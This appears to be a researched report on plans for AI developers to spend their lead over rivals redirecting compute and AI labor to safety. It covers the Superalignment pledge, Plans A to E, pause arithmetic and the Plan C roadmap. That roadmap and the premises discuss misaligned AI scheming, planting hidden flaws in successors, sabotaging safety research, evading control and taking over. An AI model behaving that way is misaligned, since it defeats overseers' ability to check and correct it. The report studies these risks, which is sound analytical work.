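# Redirecting Compute and AI Research Labor to Safety in the Months Before Transformative AI

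## The proposal and the assumptions it rests on

Some researchers, and in looser terms several companies, propose that developers of the most advanced AI redirect resources to safety before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI that can speed up research and the economy so much that people may be unable to manage what happens. Under this strategy, a developer keeps improving its systems until they can do most of the work of AI research. It then limits capability work, the research and training meant to make AI more generally capable, and uses much of its computing power, along with the AI systems that now do its research, to make the next generation safe.

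Rivals gain ground while the developer redirects compute and research labor to safety. The developer can accept this only if it began with a lead, which is the time its nearest rival would need to reach its present capability. It uses up the lead by letting rivals catch up while it does safety work, and those months form the safety window.

### Alignment, compute and AI labor

Most of the safety work is alignment research, which TIME defines as the attempt to make AI systems behave as their creators intend. This gets harder as systems improve, because developers correct a system largely by judging its output. A chief executive who asks GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the article, how to maximize profits can probably tell whether its advice would bankrupt her, but she might not be able to tell with a much more capable system.

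Compute is processing power, supplied mostly by specialized chips in data centers. Developers use it to train models and to run them. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model to improve its outputs. For a large model, this takes weeks or months and produces one set of numbers. Running the model, called inference, applies those numbers to a task, such as answering a question or writing a program. Each copy of the model uses some chips while it works, so a developer with more chips can run more copies at once.

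Compute can substitute for staff because AI systems can do research, and the amount of this AI labor depends on the compute that runs them. Suppose a safety team gets a thousand chips. It can use them for experiments, such as training small models with deliberate flaws and checking whether its tests detect the flaws. It can also use them to run copies of a strong model that design such experiments and interpret the results. The two uses compete for chips, and if none are left for experiments, the AI researchers have little to interpret.

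Chips that can do a skilled person's job are also expensive to divert to safety. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark cites an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100, a common data-center chip, should rent for more than $250,000 a year if it could run a software engineer as good as a human. That is about 15 times its current price. A developer that assigned such chips to safety would give up that much paid work, or the equivalent in faster capability research.

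### From one researcher's idea to the companies' plan

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for what he called a minimal viable product for alignment: an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Researchers also would not have to solve the full alignment problem beforehand, which Leike thought humans might be unable to do without help.

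Leike gave several reasons for thinking the smaller goal easier. Alignment research had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organization make progress by spending money on compute. Judging an idea is often easier than having one, so researchers could sample a hundred or even a million proposals from a model and keep the best. The system could also do its job without access to the open internet and without disclosing all its information to its developers, as long as it sometimes produced something useful. Leike conceded a drawback that still applies. Day-to-day alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research, so a system good at one would probably be good at the other, and it might speed up capability work more than safety.

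A year later, OpenAI adopted the idea as a corporate goal. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. The company gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date. The plan required a training method for tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, a way to validate the resulting model, and a stress test in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their techniques caught them.

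In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described handing work to AI one type of task at a time, rather than replacing his colleagues one by one, while humans concentrated on whatever remained. To get a great deal out of the system, he wanted 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated, because the work left to humans limits how much a team can produce. If humans still do 1% of the work and the automated 99% takes almost no time, the team can produce at most 100 times as much as before. The limit is 1,000 times at 99.9% automation and only 10 times at 90%.

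Ajeya Cotra said in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in effect intend to do something like this. Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. She said all three companies' public safety plans give AI a growing role in making later AI safe, though some are more explicit than others about expecting a specific period of crisis. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, says the companies' motive is a fear that humanity will get "left in the dust" if AI doesn't do the safety work.

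Cotra's version starts when the world learns that AI has automated all or nearly all research at the leading company, and that progress once expected to take ten or even thirty years may now take one or two years, or six months. The systems may not be very dangerous at first. Society then redirects as much AI labor as it can from further AI research to protection, which for Cotra includes defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases as well as alignment. She thinks of the share of AI labor going to further acceleration as a dial between 100%, the default, and 0%, a full stop. Lowering that share is compatible with a pause, which she would want because twelve months seems to her far too short. The plan adds a proposal for what to do during the pause.

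The proposal assumes that AI systems will become very useful for safety research before they become uncontrollable. Cotra wants the period in between to last at least six months, even without a drastic slowdown, so that people have time to notice it. If a system went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, nobody could respond. The proposal also depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Systems might become superb at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else, in which case the developer would know that time was short but have no AI help with safety research.

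### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses two feedback loops to argue against leaving safety to people and simply giving them more time. He starts from a simplified world with one developer. The developer's capability frontier is the most capable system it has built, and its safety range is the highest level of capability it knows how to handle safely. Things go well as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

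In the capability loop, AI systems do research that produces more capable systems, which do better research, so frontier capabilities improve faster and faster. In the safety loop, the developer applies the systems it can already use safely to alignment, risk measurement and ways of restraining development. This work widens the safety range, so the developer can safely use stronger systems, which widen the range further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or else restrain it.

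Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes capability research ten times faster while alignment research continues at human speed. In a year, the frontier advances by ten years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the safety range widens by only one year's worth. The developer would have to slow capability research to a tenth of its new speed to restore the old balance. Carlsmith concludes that if the problem is fairly hard, and nobody restrains capability by a large amount, this leads to systems too capable to control. His argument shows what follows if AI can do capability research but not alignment research, and leaves open whether AI can do alignment research well.

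The capability and safety loops differ more than the picture suggests. A company can see whether a new model scores higher or earns more, and it can retry a capability experiment that fails. It is harder to tell whether alignment work has succeeded, and some failures may allow no second attempt. Carlsmith acknowledges that restraint also limits safety work. If a developer stops the capability frontier from rising, it gets no better AI labor for safety, so the safety loop continues but stops accelerating.

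Some people reject the safety loop altogether. Carlsmith cites Connor Leahy and colleagues, who think that people must solve alignment before they can use AI labor safely and effectively, and that no one has explained how they would solve it. As he understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organization, goes further and doubts that humans at their present level of intelligence can do it. Carlsmith replies that a plan resting only on restraint, or only on human researchers, carries a heavy burden of proof, because long global pauses are hard to achieve. That seems right as a reason to try AI labor in earnest, though it is not evidence that the attempt will succeed.

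### How far automation had come by late 2026

The plan takes effect when AI can do most AI research, and in autumn 2026 AI could do much of it under supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," which does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It notes that such a system could also do alignment research, but warns that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

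Its figures show that in mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the humans worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

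Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds results from outside tests. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the findings, AI systems rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. Anthropic grants that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

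A company that publishes such evidence is assessing its own progress, and investors and competitors read the assessment. Cotra would rather know the fraction of a company's code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, since that would show how much authority people have given up.

An independent test was less encouraging. Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results as conference submissions. Clark reports that the agents solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both submissions because the experiments were weak and nothing in them was new. Two papers are a small sample. Clark also reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics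 and computer science, so the weakness is not a general inability to produce new results. But humans had already posed those problems, and proofs are comparatively easy to check, whereas much alignment research has neither advantage.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for switching at the threshold needs six things to be true.

1. There is a lead to spend. A developer can slow down alone only for as long as its rivals remain behind. Cotra's guess is that when AI starts to automate much of AI research, the leading few companies will be within about a month of one another, although self-reinforcing growth could widen the gaps later.

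2. The developer will make the switch. Cotra thinks failure is likeliest here. The companies have given no figure for the share of AI labor they would redirect, and competitors will be pressing them hardest at just that moment. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able human workers might, she suggests, put 100 of them on safety, which is one in a thousand. She thinks the whole window could be brief, perhaps a year or less, as Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarizes her view. A company that had planned nothing in advance could spend much of it debating.

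3. The redirected resources go to real safety work. Compute withdrawn from one project does not flow to safety by itself. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, and within a week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2%. Increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop. Even a company that means to fund safety has to decide what counts, and Leike's point about the overlap with ordinary machine-learning research makes that hard.

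4. AI labor speeds that work enough. The research must be finished, or far enough along to matter, before the lead runs out. Carlsmith worries that the abilities needed for safety work may arrive well after those needed for capability research.

5. The results can be trusted. Humans may fail to recognize bad alignment research, and a misaligned system may sabotage it, to name two of Carlsmith's objections. Cotra describes the resulting bind: if people check everything, they slow the work to human speed, and if they stop checking, they may hand AI systems the power to take over.

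6. Waiting for the threshold beats acting earlier. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research and still unable to disempower humanity. If a developer can afford only a limited slowdown, a month there buys more safety work than a month beforehand. But he doubts that the budget is fixed, since earlier restraint may make later restraint easier, and he finds it reasonable to distrust anyone who promises to race to the brink and then brake.

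The first five premises must all hold for the switch to work. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about one time in three. But they are not independent, because the length of the lead strongly affects whether the others hold. A developer a year ahead can manage with slower AI labor and check more of the results by hand. With a one-month lead, almost all of the work would have to be done quickly and correctly the first time. The sixth premise is a comparison, and someone could accept the other five and still want the developer to start moving compute to safety now.

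## How long a developer's lead lasts and how it can be spent

### What counts as a lead

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. It has to be forecast, because it depends on how fast the rival works from now on. Researchers can measure only how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the team that runs the coding benchmark WeirdML, gives an example of a lead that lasted about 4.3 months. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reached new levels on several tests, on September 12, 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek matched some of those scores with its R1 model on January 20, 2025. This gap applies only to that level of capability and doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to match whatever OpenAI had built by January.

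If the rival retraces the leader's steps at the same speed, the two measures agree. But a rival can go faster by studying the leader's advances or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. It can also go slower, for instance because it has fewer chips. If a rival is where the leader was six months ago and can cover the same ground twice as fast by copying, the lead is three months.

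A US company has one lead over other US companies and another over Chinese companies. If it slows down alone, the shorter lead limits how long it can do so without being overtaken. The lead over Chinese companies becomes the limit only if US developers slow down together, either by agreement or because their government makes them.

### Plans A to D

The time a developer gets depends on who else is willing to act. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will and adds a Plan E for the case where hardly anyone tries.

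| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that buys |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A little compute, and no pause |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and there is no track record of such events to check them against. The ordering of the plans is easier to defend than the numbers, because each step down the table leaves less time for the same work.

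Plan A needs a deal between the United States and China that both sides can verify. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan's text, explains the version from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The two countries would trace existing chips, move them to data centers that both can audit, and together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, then use those systems for roughly ten years of alignment work.

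Even under this plan, the signatories would have only as long as their lead over a possible cheater lasted. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes Plan B, nicknamed "burn the lead," in which the US government helps build a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable systems it can still control, and then spends the lead on automated alignment research. It would cooperate with willing AI projects and sabotage unwilling ones, including Chinese ones. Marsh, who worked closely with the AI Futures Project, considers this much worse than a deal. China might see what the US was aiming for and escalate, possibly to war, and leaders could use the race as an excuse for secrecy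 and gathering power.

Under Plan D, the company never slows down. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a rushed company where ten employees take misalignment seriously and management does not. The ten have little political capital, and the company will remove their safeguards unless these use few resources and don't make colleagues' work harder. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's compute.

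Commenters on the post thought that was too generous. One reasoned that ten people on a research staff of a thousand, or 1%, would probably get about 0.3% of the compute, because safety teams use less of it and their work is worth less to the company. He also thought almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work, though he allowed that the team might monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact. His objection seems right about large companies with complicated systems. It weakens the case for Plan D but doesn't defeat it, since he also thought 0.3% of the compute was enough for useful safety work.

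Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. Marsh also thinks C and D are the most likely, but would put early effort into making A and B possible by informing the government better and preparing to verify a deal. They disagree mainly about how much a government can still learn and build in the next few years.

### Plan C step by step

Plan C is the closest to what the companies say they intend. The AI Futures Project has published a draft roadmap for it by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who present it as rough working notes. They assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals, and that its leaders will make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but are still inclined to press on and take a large risk to win.

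The roadmap's first phase, preparation, is already under way. It lasts until AI makes the company's researchers work more than three times as fast, or until it can do virtually all of the job a fairly senior research engineer had in early 2025. Before that point, AI systems are too weak to be a major danger in themselves or to transform safety research.

The next phase is mitigation and elicitation. The systems are now capable enough that scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while pretending to cooperate, would be dangerous. The company responds with what researchers call control, which means restrictions and monitoring designed to prevent serious harm even if a system is trying to get around them. The authors rank as the worst danger that a misaligned system plants hidden flaws in its successor, followed by sabotage of safety research. The system would have plenty of opportunity to plant flaws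 because the company will be using it to design the next model's algorithms and produce its training data.

Elicitation, which means getting a system to do its best work, is harder for safety than for programming because AI tends to be worst at work that is hard to check. The company also uses AI labor to gain time. For example, AI might design better ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations that convince a government of the danger. If this succeeds, the company may end up in Plan B or Plan A and have years to work instead of months.

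The pause begins at a threshold called Min-H, for "minimum handoff." This is the lowest level of general capability at which humans could hand over safety research and the main decisions to AI systems, if those systems were also trustworthy. With further tuning, such systems could at least automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. Min-H depends only on capability, so a badly misaligned system can reach it. During the pause, the company stops raising general capability, makes narrow improvements where safety work needs them, and uses most of its lead to find out whether it can trust the systems it already has.

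The pause ends with handoff, after which AI systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. The authors recommend handing over at Min-H, once alignment looks robust enough. They argue that such systems could manage the situation better than humans because they work so much faster.

### Why stop there

A later pause yields more safety work per month, as Carlsmith argues, and lets researchers study systems closer to the dangerous ones, but each increase in capability adds risk. The case for delaying the pause is supposed to end at Min-H, because systems at that level can, by definition, already do what handoff requires.

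This reasoning depends on the company being able to keep the risk fairly low on the way to Min-H, an assumption the roadmap doesn't spell out. The authors expect control to keep working somewhat beyond that threshold, but say this is uncertain. If control fails earlier, the company will have taken its largest risks before the pause starts.

Min-H may also be hard to recognize. Larsen's 80% interval for how much AI will have sped up AI research by then runs from 5 to 100 times. The speedup depends on the order in which AI abilities arrive. If the ability to do conceptual safety work comes late, the company will have to push general capability very far before its systems reach Min-H. At a speedup of 20 times, a company that noticed the threshold a month late would have overshot it by as much progress as used to take 20 months.

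The authors describe several situations in which a company should pause earlier. Control might stop working below Min-H, although they would accept some extra danger at that stage to leave more time for the handoff. A company with an unusually long lead could stop early and still have months left at Min-H. Poor security is another reason, because a rival that relies on stolen models gains little when the leader slows down.

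A company might also have reasons to go past Min-H before handing over. More capable systems would help if their ability limited safety research, but the authors expect the limit to be human checking, which would leave smarter systems waiting. A company might also continue if it had strong reason to believe that its methods prevent scheming at higher capability levels, or if it wanted an alternative to handing over, such as using AI to enhance human intelligence. In Plan D, the safety team has no say over when the company stops, so the team may have to wait for better systems just to finish the basic research.

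### What the reserve is for

A company that spent its whole lead before handoff would leave the AI systems that take over level with a careless rival, which is the position the company had tried to escape. Those systems would still have to build a more capable generation safely. If a careful generation takes three months to develop and a careless one takes two, a leader with two months in reserve can build two careful generations before its rival draws level.

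Keeping part of the lead in reserve for after handoff is less important if the AI systems find an alignment method that takes so few resources that rivals adopt it voluntarily. If safety continues to take substantial resources, the AI systems must stay ahead of competitors while devoting those resources to it, or stop competitors through regulation, a deal or sabotage. Each extra month of pausing before handoff adds evidence that handoff is safe but leaves one less month of lead for afterward. The developer has reason to pause longer if the AI systems show signs of scheming, and to end the pause sooner if a rival is gaining ground.

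The authors write that even if a company follows this plan, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months may not be enough. They offer the plan as the best use of limited resources, and expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They think companies will probably continue past the thresholds while keeping humans formally in charge, until the humans can no longer follow what is going on. This would amount to a handoff that nobody had decided on or prepared for.

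### How long the lead is now

US companies' leads over one another are short. Cotra's guess of about a month fits the limited public record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Google took the highest score with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. OpenAI passed it 23 days later, Google retook first place after another 70 days, and OpenAI went ahead again 14 days after that, in March 2026. The margins were about a point or less, while the uncertainty range around each score spanned ten points or more, so it is fairer to call the two companies level than to say either had a usable lead.

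The usual evidence for how far China is behind is the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and counting only those changes the recent results very little. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on its scale. Its earlier estimate was three months. Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, got a score that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

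The WeirdML team's analysis suggests that such figures are too low. For a series of scores on each of 17 benchmarks, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach the score and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. This is probably because developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests.

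The larger figure also has problems. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. Still, the private tests are probably the better guide here, since practicing for test questions does not enable a rival to automate AI research. The team suspects that the gap on real work is even larger, but presents this as speculation.

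All these measurements cover only gaps that open models have already closed. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long open models took to match the score of 51, and can't be used to date when they will reach 60.

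A September 2026 outline for an emergency US–China agreement places China about six months behind the US frontier, and eight to ten months behind Anthropic's Mythos class of models once China's slower build-up of computing power is taken into account. The author guesses that if the US stopped, China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up fully, because it would no longer have new US models to distill or new US methods to study. This figure best matches the definition of a lead, since it describes what would happen during a pause, but it is also the least supported by measurement.

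These figures can't establish how capable the companies' unreleased systems are. The benchmark comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company's best system may not be among them. A developer deciding whether to pause would therefore have to guess how its own best system compares with its competitors'.

### The arithmetic of spending it

Let L be the lead and R the part held back for after handoff, both in months of progress at the rival's normal pace. Let r be the rival's actual pace during the slowdown and s the leader's, each as a fraction of that same normal pace. Every month, the gap shrinks by r − s. The slowdown can therefore last

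T = (L − R) / (r − s).

A leader with a six-month lead that holds two months in reserve has four months to use. If the leader stops completely (s = 0) and the rival continues as before (r = 1), the pause lasts four months. If the leader instead continues at half speed (s = 0.5), the slowdown lasts eight months.

If pace is proportional to resources, a company puts the equivalent of four months of full effort into safety whether it runs at half speed for eight months or stops capability work for four, because at half speed half of its resources stay in capability work. Half speed is better for work that needs calendar time, such as long experiments or human review, and it yields more capable AI labor along the way. A full stop is better if the next step up in capability is itself dangerous.

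If the rival slows to 0.6 of its former pace when it has no leader to copy, a full stop lasts 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7 months. The 0.6 is illustrative. The September estimate implies a value between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on whether one compares its 10 to 14 months with the six-month gap or the eight-to-ten-month one. A full stop would last five months at 0.8 and ten months at 0.4.

If the leader drops to half speed against a rival at 0.6, the formula gives 40 months, which is not credible. A leader that is still advancing produces new models and ideas for the rival to copy, so the rival would not slow down nearly as much. The formula has the same weakness for a full stop if the leader's existing models stay on sale, because rivals can keep learning from them for a while.

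An error in estimating the lead has a proportionally larger effect on the pause, because the reserve stays the same size. If a company holds two months in reserve and believes its lead is six months, it will expect to have four months for a pause. If the lead is really four months, it has only two, so a lead one-third shorter than expected halves the pause. A company that discovered the error only when its rival announced a new model would already have used part of its reserve.

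### When the lead is not what it seems

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capability without the months of work that produced it, so the developer's lead on that model is gone in a day. According to the roadmap, if China's progress comes mostly from leaked US models and methods, slowing down early gives up almost none of the US lead, because China has less to steal and slows down as well. US companies could match the pace at which China would advance anyway. In the formula, r and s are then nearly equal, and the slowdown can continue for a very long time.

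That holds only while the rival depends on the leader. Once the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can continue without further thefts, limited by its chips. So the conclusion is most reliable early on and could fail around the time the leader reaches Min-H, when it plans to pause. Marsh thinks data centers able to resist attacks by states would massively reduce the risk of theft, though he is unsure overall about building them.

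A developer that needs to keep two months of its lead in reserve has nothing to spend if its closest rival is only one month behind. Marsh sees three choices for a leader in general: race on and hand over to superhuman AI, sabotage the others, or make a deal. He considers the first two terrible because racing probably ends in an AI takeover and sabotage might end in a world war.

A deal between US companies looks more feasible. Under the September outline, the president would bring them together to sign a charter committing them to check on one another and report to the government. If all of them kept to it, the limit would become China's lag of 10 to 14 months, which leaves 8 to 12 months after a two-month reserve. That is longer than Plan C's range of two to nine months, and most of the gain comes from removing the domestic race. But a company that secretly continued would soon be ahead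 of the others, so the gain depends on how well the checking works.

The leader could also let its rivals overtake it. Under this option, which the roadmap calls self-immolation, the company permanently stops raising capability, puts everything into safety and gives the results to whoever builds the more capable systems. It needs no reserve, because it will not be the one handing over, and its only deadline is when its successor hands over. Giving up the lead also sends governments a signal that is hard to dismiss, since few companies do so without a serious reason.

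This option then depends on whether the new leader uses the research. The authors doubt that it would, but they also warn that a company has a selfish interest in believing that its rival wouldn't. In any case, they think chief executives are quite unlikely to agree to fall behind. Shlegeris offers some support for the option. He suggests that if a careless company is clearly ahead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt, and worry less about the risks from their own models. The ten people inside the careless company could then install the resulting safety measures, provided that these required few resources and did not get in anyone's way.

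## Compute promised to safety teams and what they received

A company can use its lead over competitors for safety research only if it gives its safety researchers the chips to do it. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fixed share of its compute to alignment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back parts of their work on safety grounds. Both episodes offer evidence about whether a company would redirect its compute and AI research labor to safety.

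### The pledge of July 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The announcement worded the compute pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research but said it expected many teams to contribute.

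In both wordings, the 20% applies only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The stated purpose is also narrow, covering only the alignment of systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer. The wordings differ on who gets the compute. "This effort" most naturally means the new team, while the longer version could include others. Neither includes a schedule, a unit of measurement or a way for outsiders to check.

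The pledge was easy to mistake for a larger one. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date," so its readers could think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would acquire over four years. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount," as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so the company's existing alignment research now depended on what happened to the new team.

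### Refused requests and resignations

The team, which had numbered about 25, lasted roughly ten months. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike announced his resignation two days later, and OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Kahn relied on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was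 among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Leike supported part of this on the record, writing after he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute," which confirms a shortage but not its size. The unnamed sources told Kahn that they feared for their jobs or their equity. OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it, although Altman said the company had never done so. The sources may also have had a grievance, and their agreement with one another doesn't rule that out.

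The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the shortage had affected the team from the start. If the five are right, the pledge depended heavily on Sutskever, whom the sources described as the only team member with enough influence to secure compute for the team. A shortage from the start would mean that OpenAI had never included the promised compute in its budget.

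The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by describing an approach with much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. That is a coherent reason to move compute away from Superalignment, but it differs from the policy OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

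More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Sharon Goldman, 2024) cites an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, that about 30 people had worked on the safety of future, more general AI and only about 16 remained by August. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

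### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In a letter published in July 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor the 20% pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was giving to safety research if not.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter said the compute had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The next day Altman repeated this in a post, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), that promised at least 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company." Neither man said how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

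OpenAI has a point about who would receive the compute, because its 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. The change of purpose is harder to defend, because the announcement promised compute for aligning superintelligence, while Kwon and Altman referred to safety in general. Under their wording, work to stop ChatGPT from producing abusive text would count toward the 20%, although the announcement had treated the safety of current models as separate work.

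The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation does not identify who supplied the figure. The New Yorker drew on internal memos by Sutskever and on notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes can't be the source, because he left OpenAI years before the team existed. If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was smaller, since older chips do less work.

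In the New Yorker article, Altman said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

Amodei's notes also describe an earlier promise, similar to the option of permanently giving up the lead. He had pressed for a clause in OpenAI's charter that would make the company stop competing with a rival that came closer to building general AI safely, and donate its resources to that rival. According to his notes, he discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. Amodei now leads a competitor, so this account needs independent support. If it is right, Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from keeping the promise, even if OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep it.

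### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

Arithmetic shows how far apart the readings are. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could supply one unit of computing a year and that its capacity then tripled every year. OpenAI would have 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in the four years, or 40 in all.

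| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all compute | Share in year one | Share in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, kept running | 0.8 | 2% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 0.2 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.2% |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured, although many people seem to have understood it as a fifth of all compute. "Secured" is vague, since it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would raise all the figures for 2023 capacity.

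Growth in total compute accounts for most of the difference. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for alignment and kept that number fixed, those chips would make up under 1% of its compute by the fourth year. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the four-year total would be 15 units, and the same chips would supply about 5% of it.

The table's readings imply 20% or 5% for the first year, the only year the team existed. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is below both, but it is consistent with a plan to deliver most of the compute at the end of the four years. In that case, nobody could say OpenAI had broken the promise before July 2027, and OpenAI could supply all 0.2 units with only 0.7% of year four's compute, or all 0.8 units with 3%. Other teams' alignment work might also count toward the total, and outsiders don't know how much compute those teams used.

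Late delivery would have done little for a team that closed in the first year. The arithmetic also means that a promise measured in today's chips may amount to very little by the time a company's planned safety window opens. Several proposals from 2026 would instead bind developers to minimum shares of the compute they have at the time.

### The call for a third, and what companies disclose

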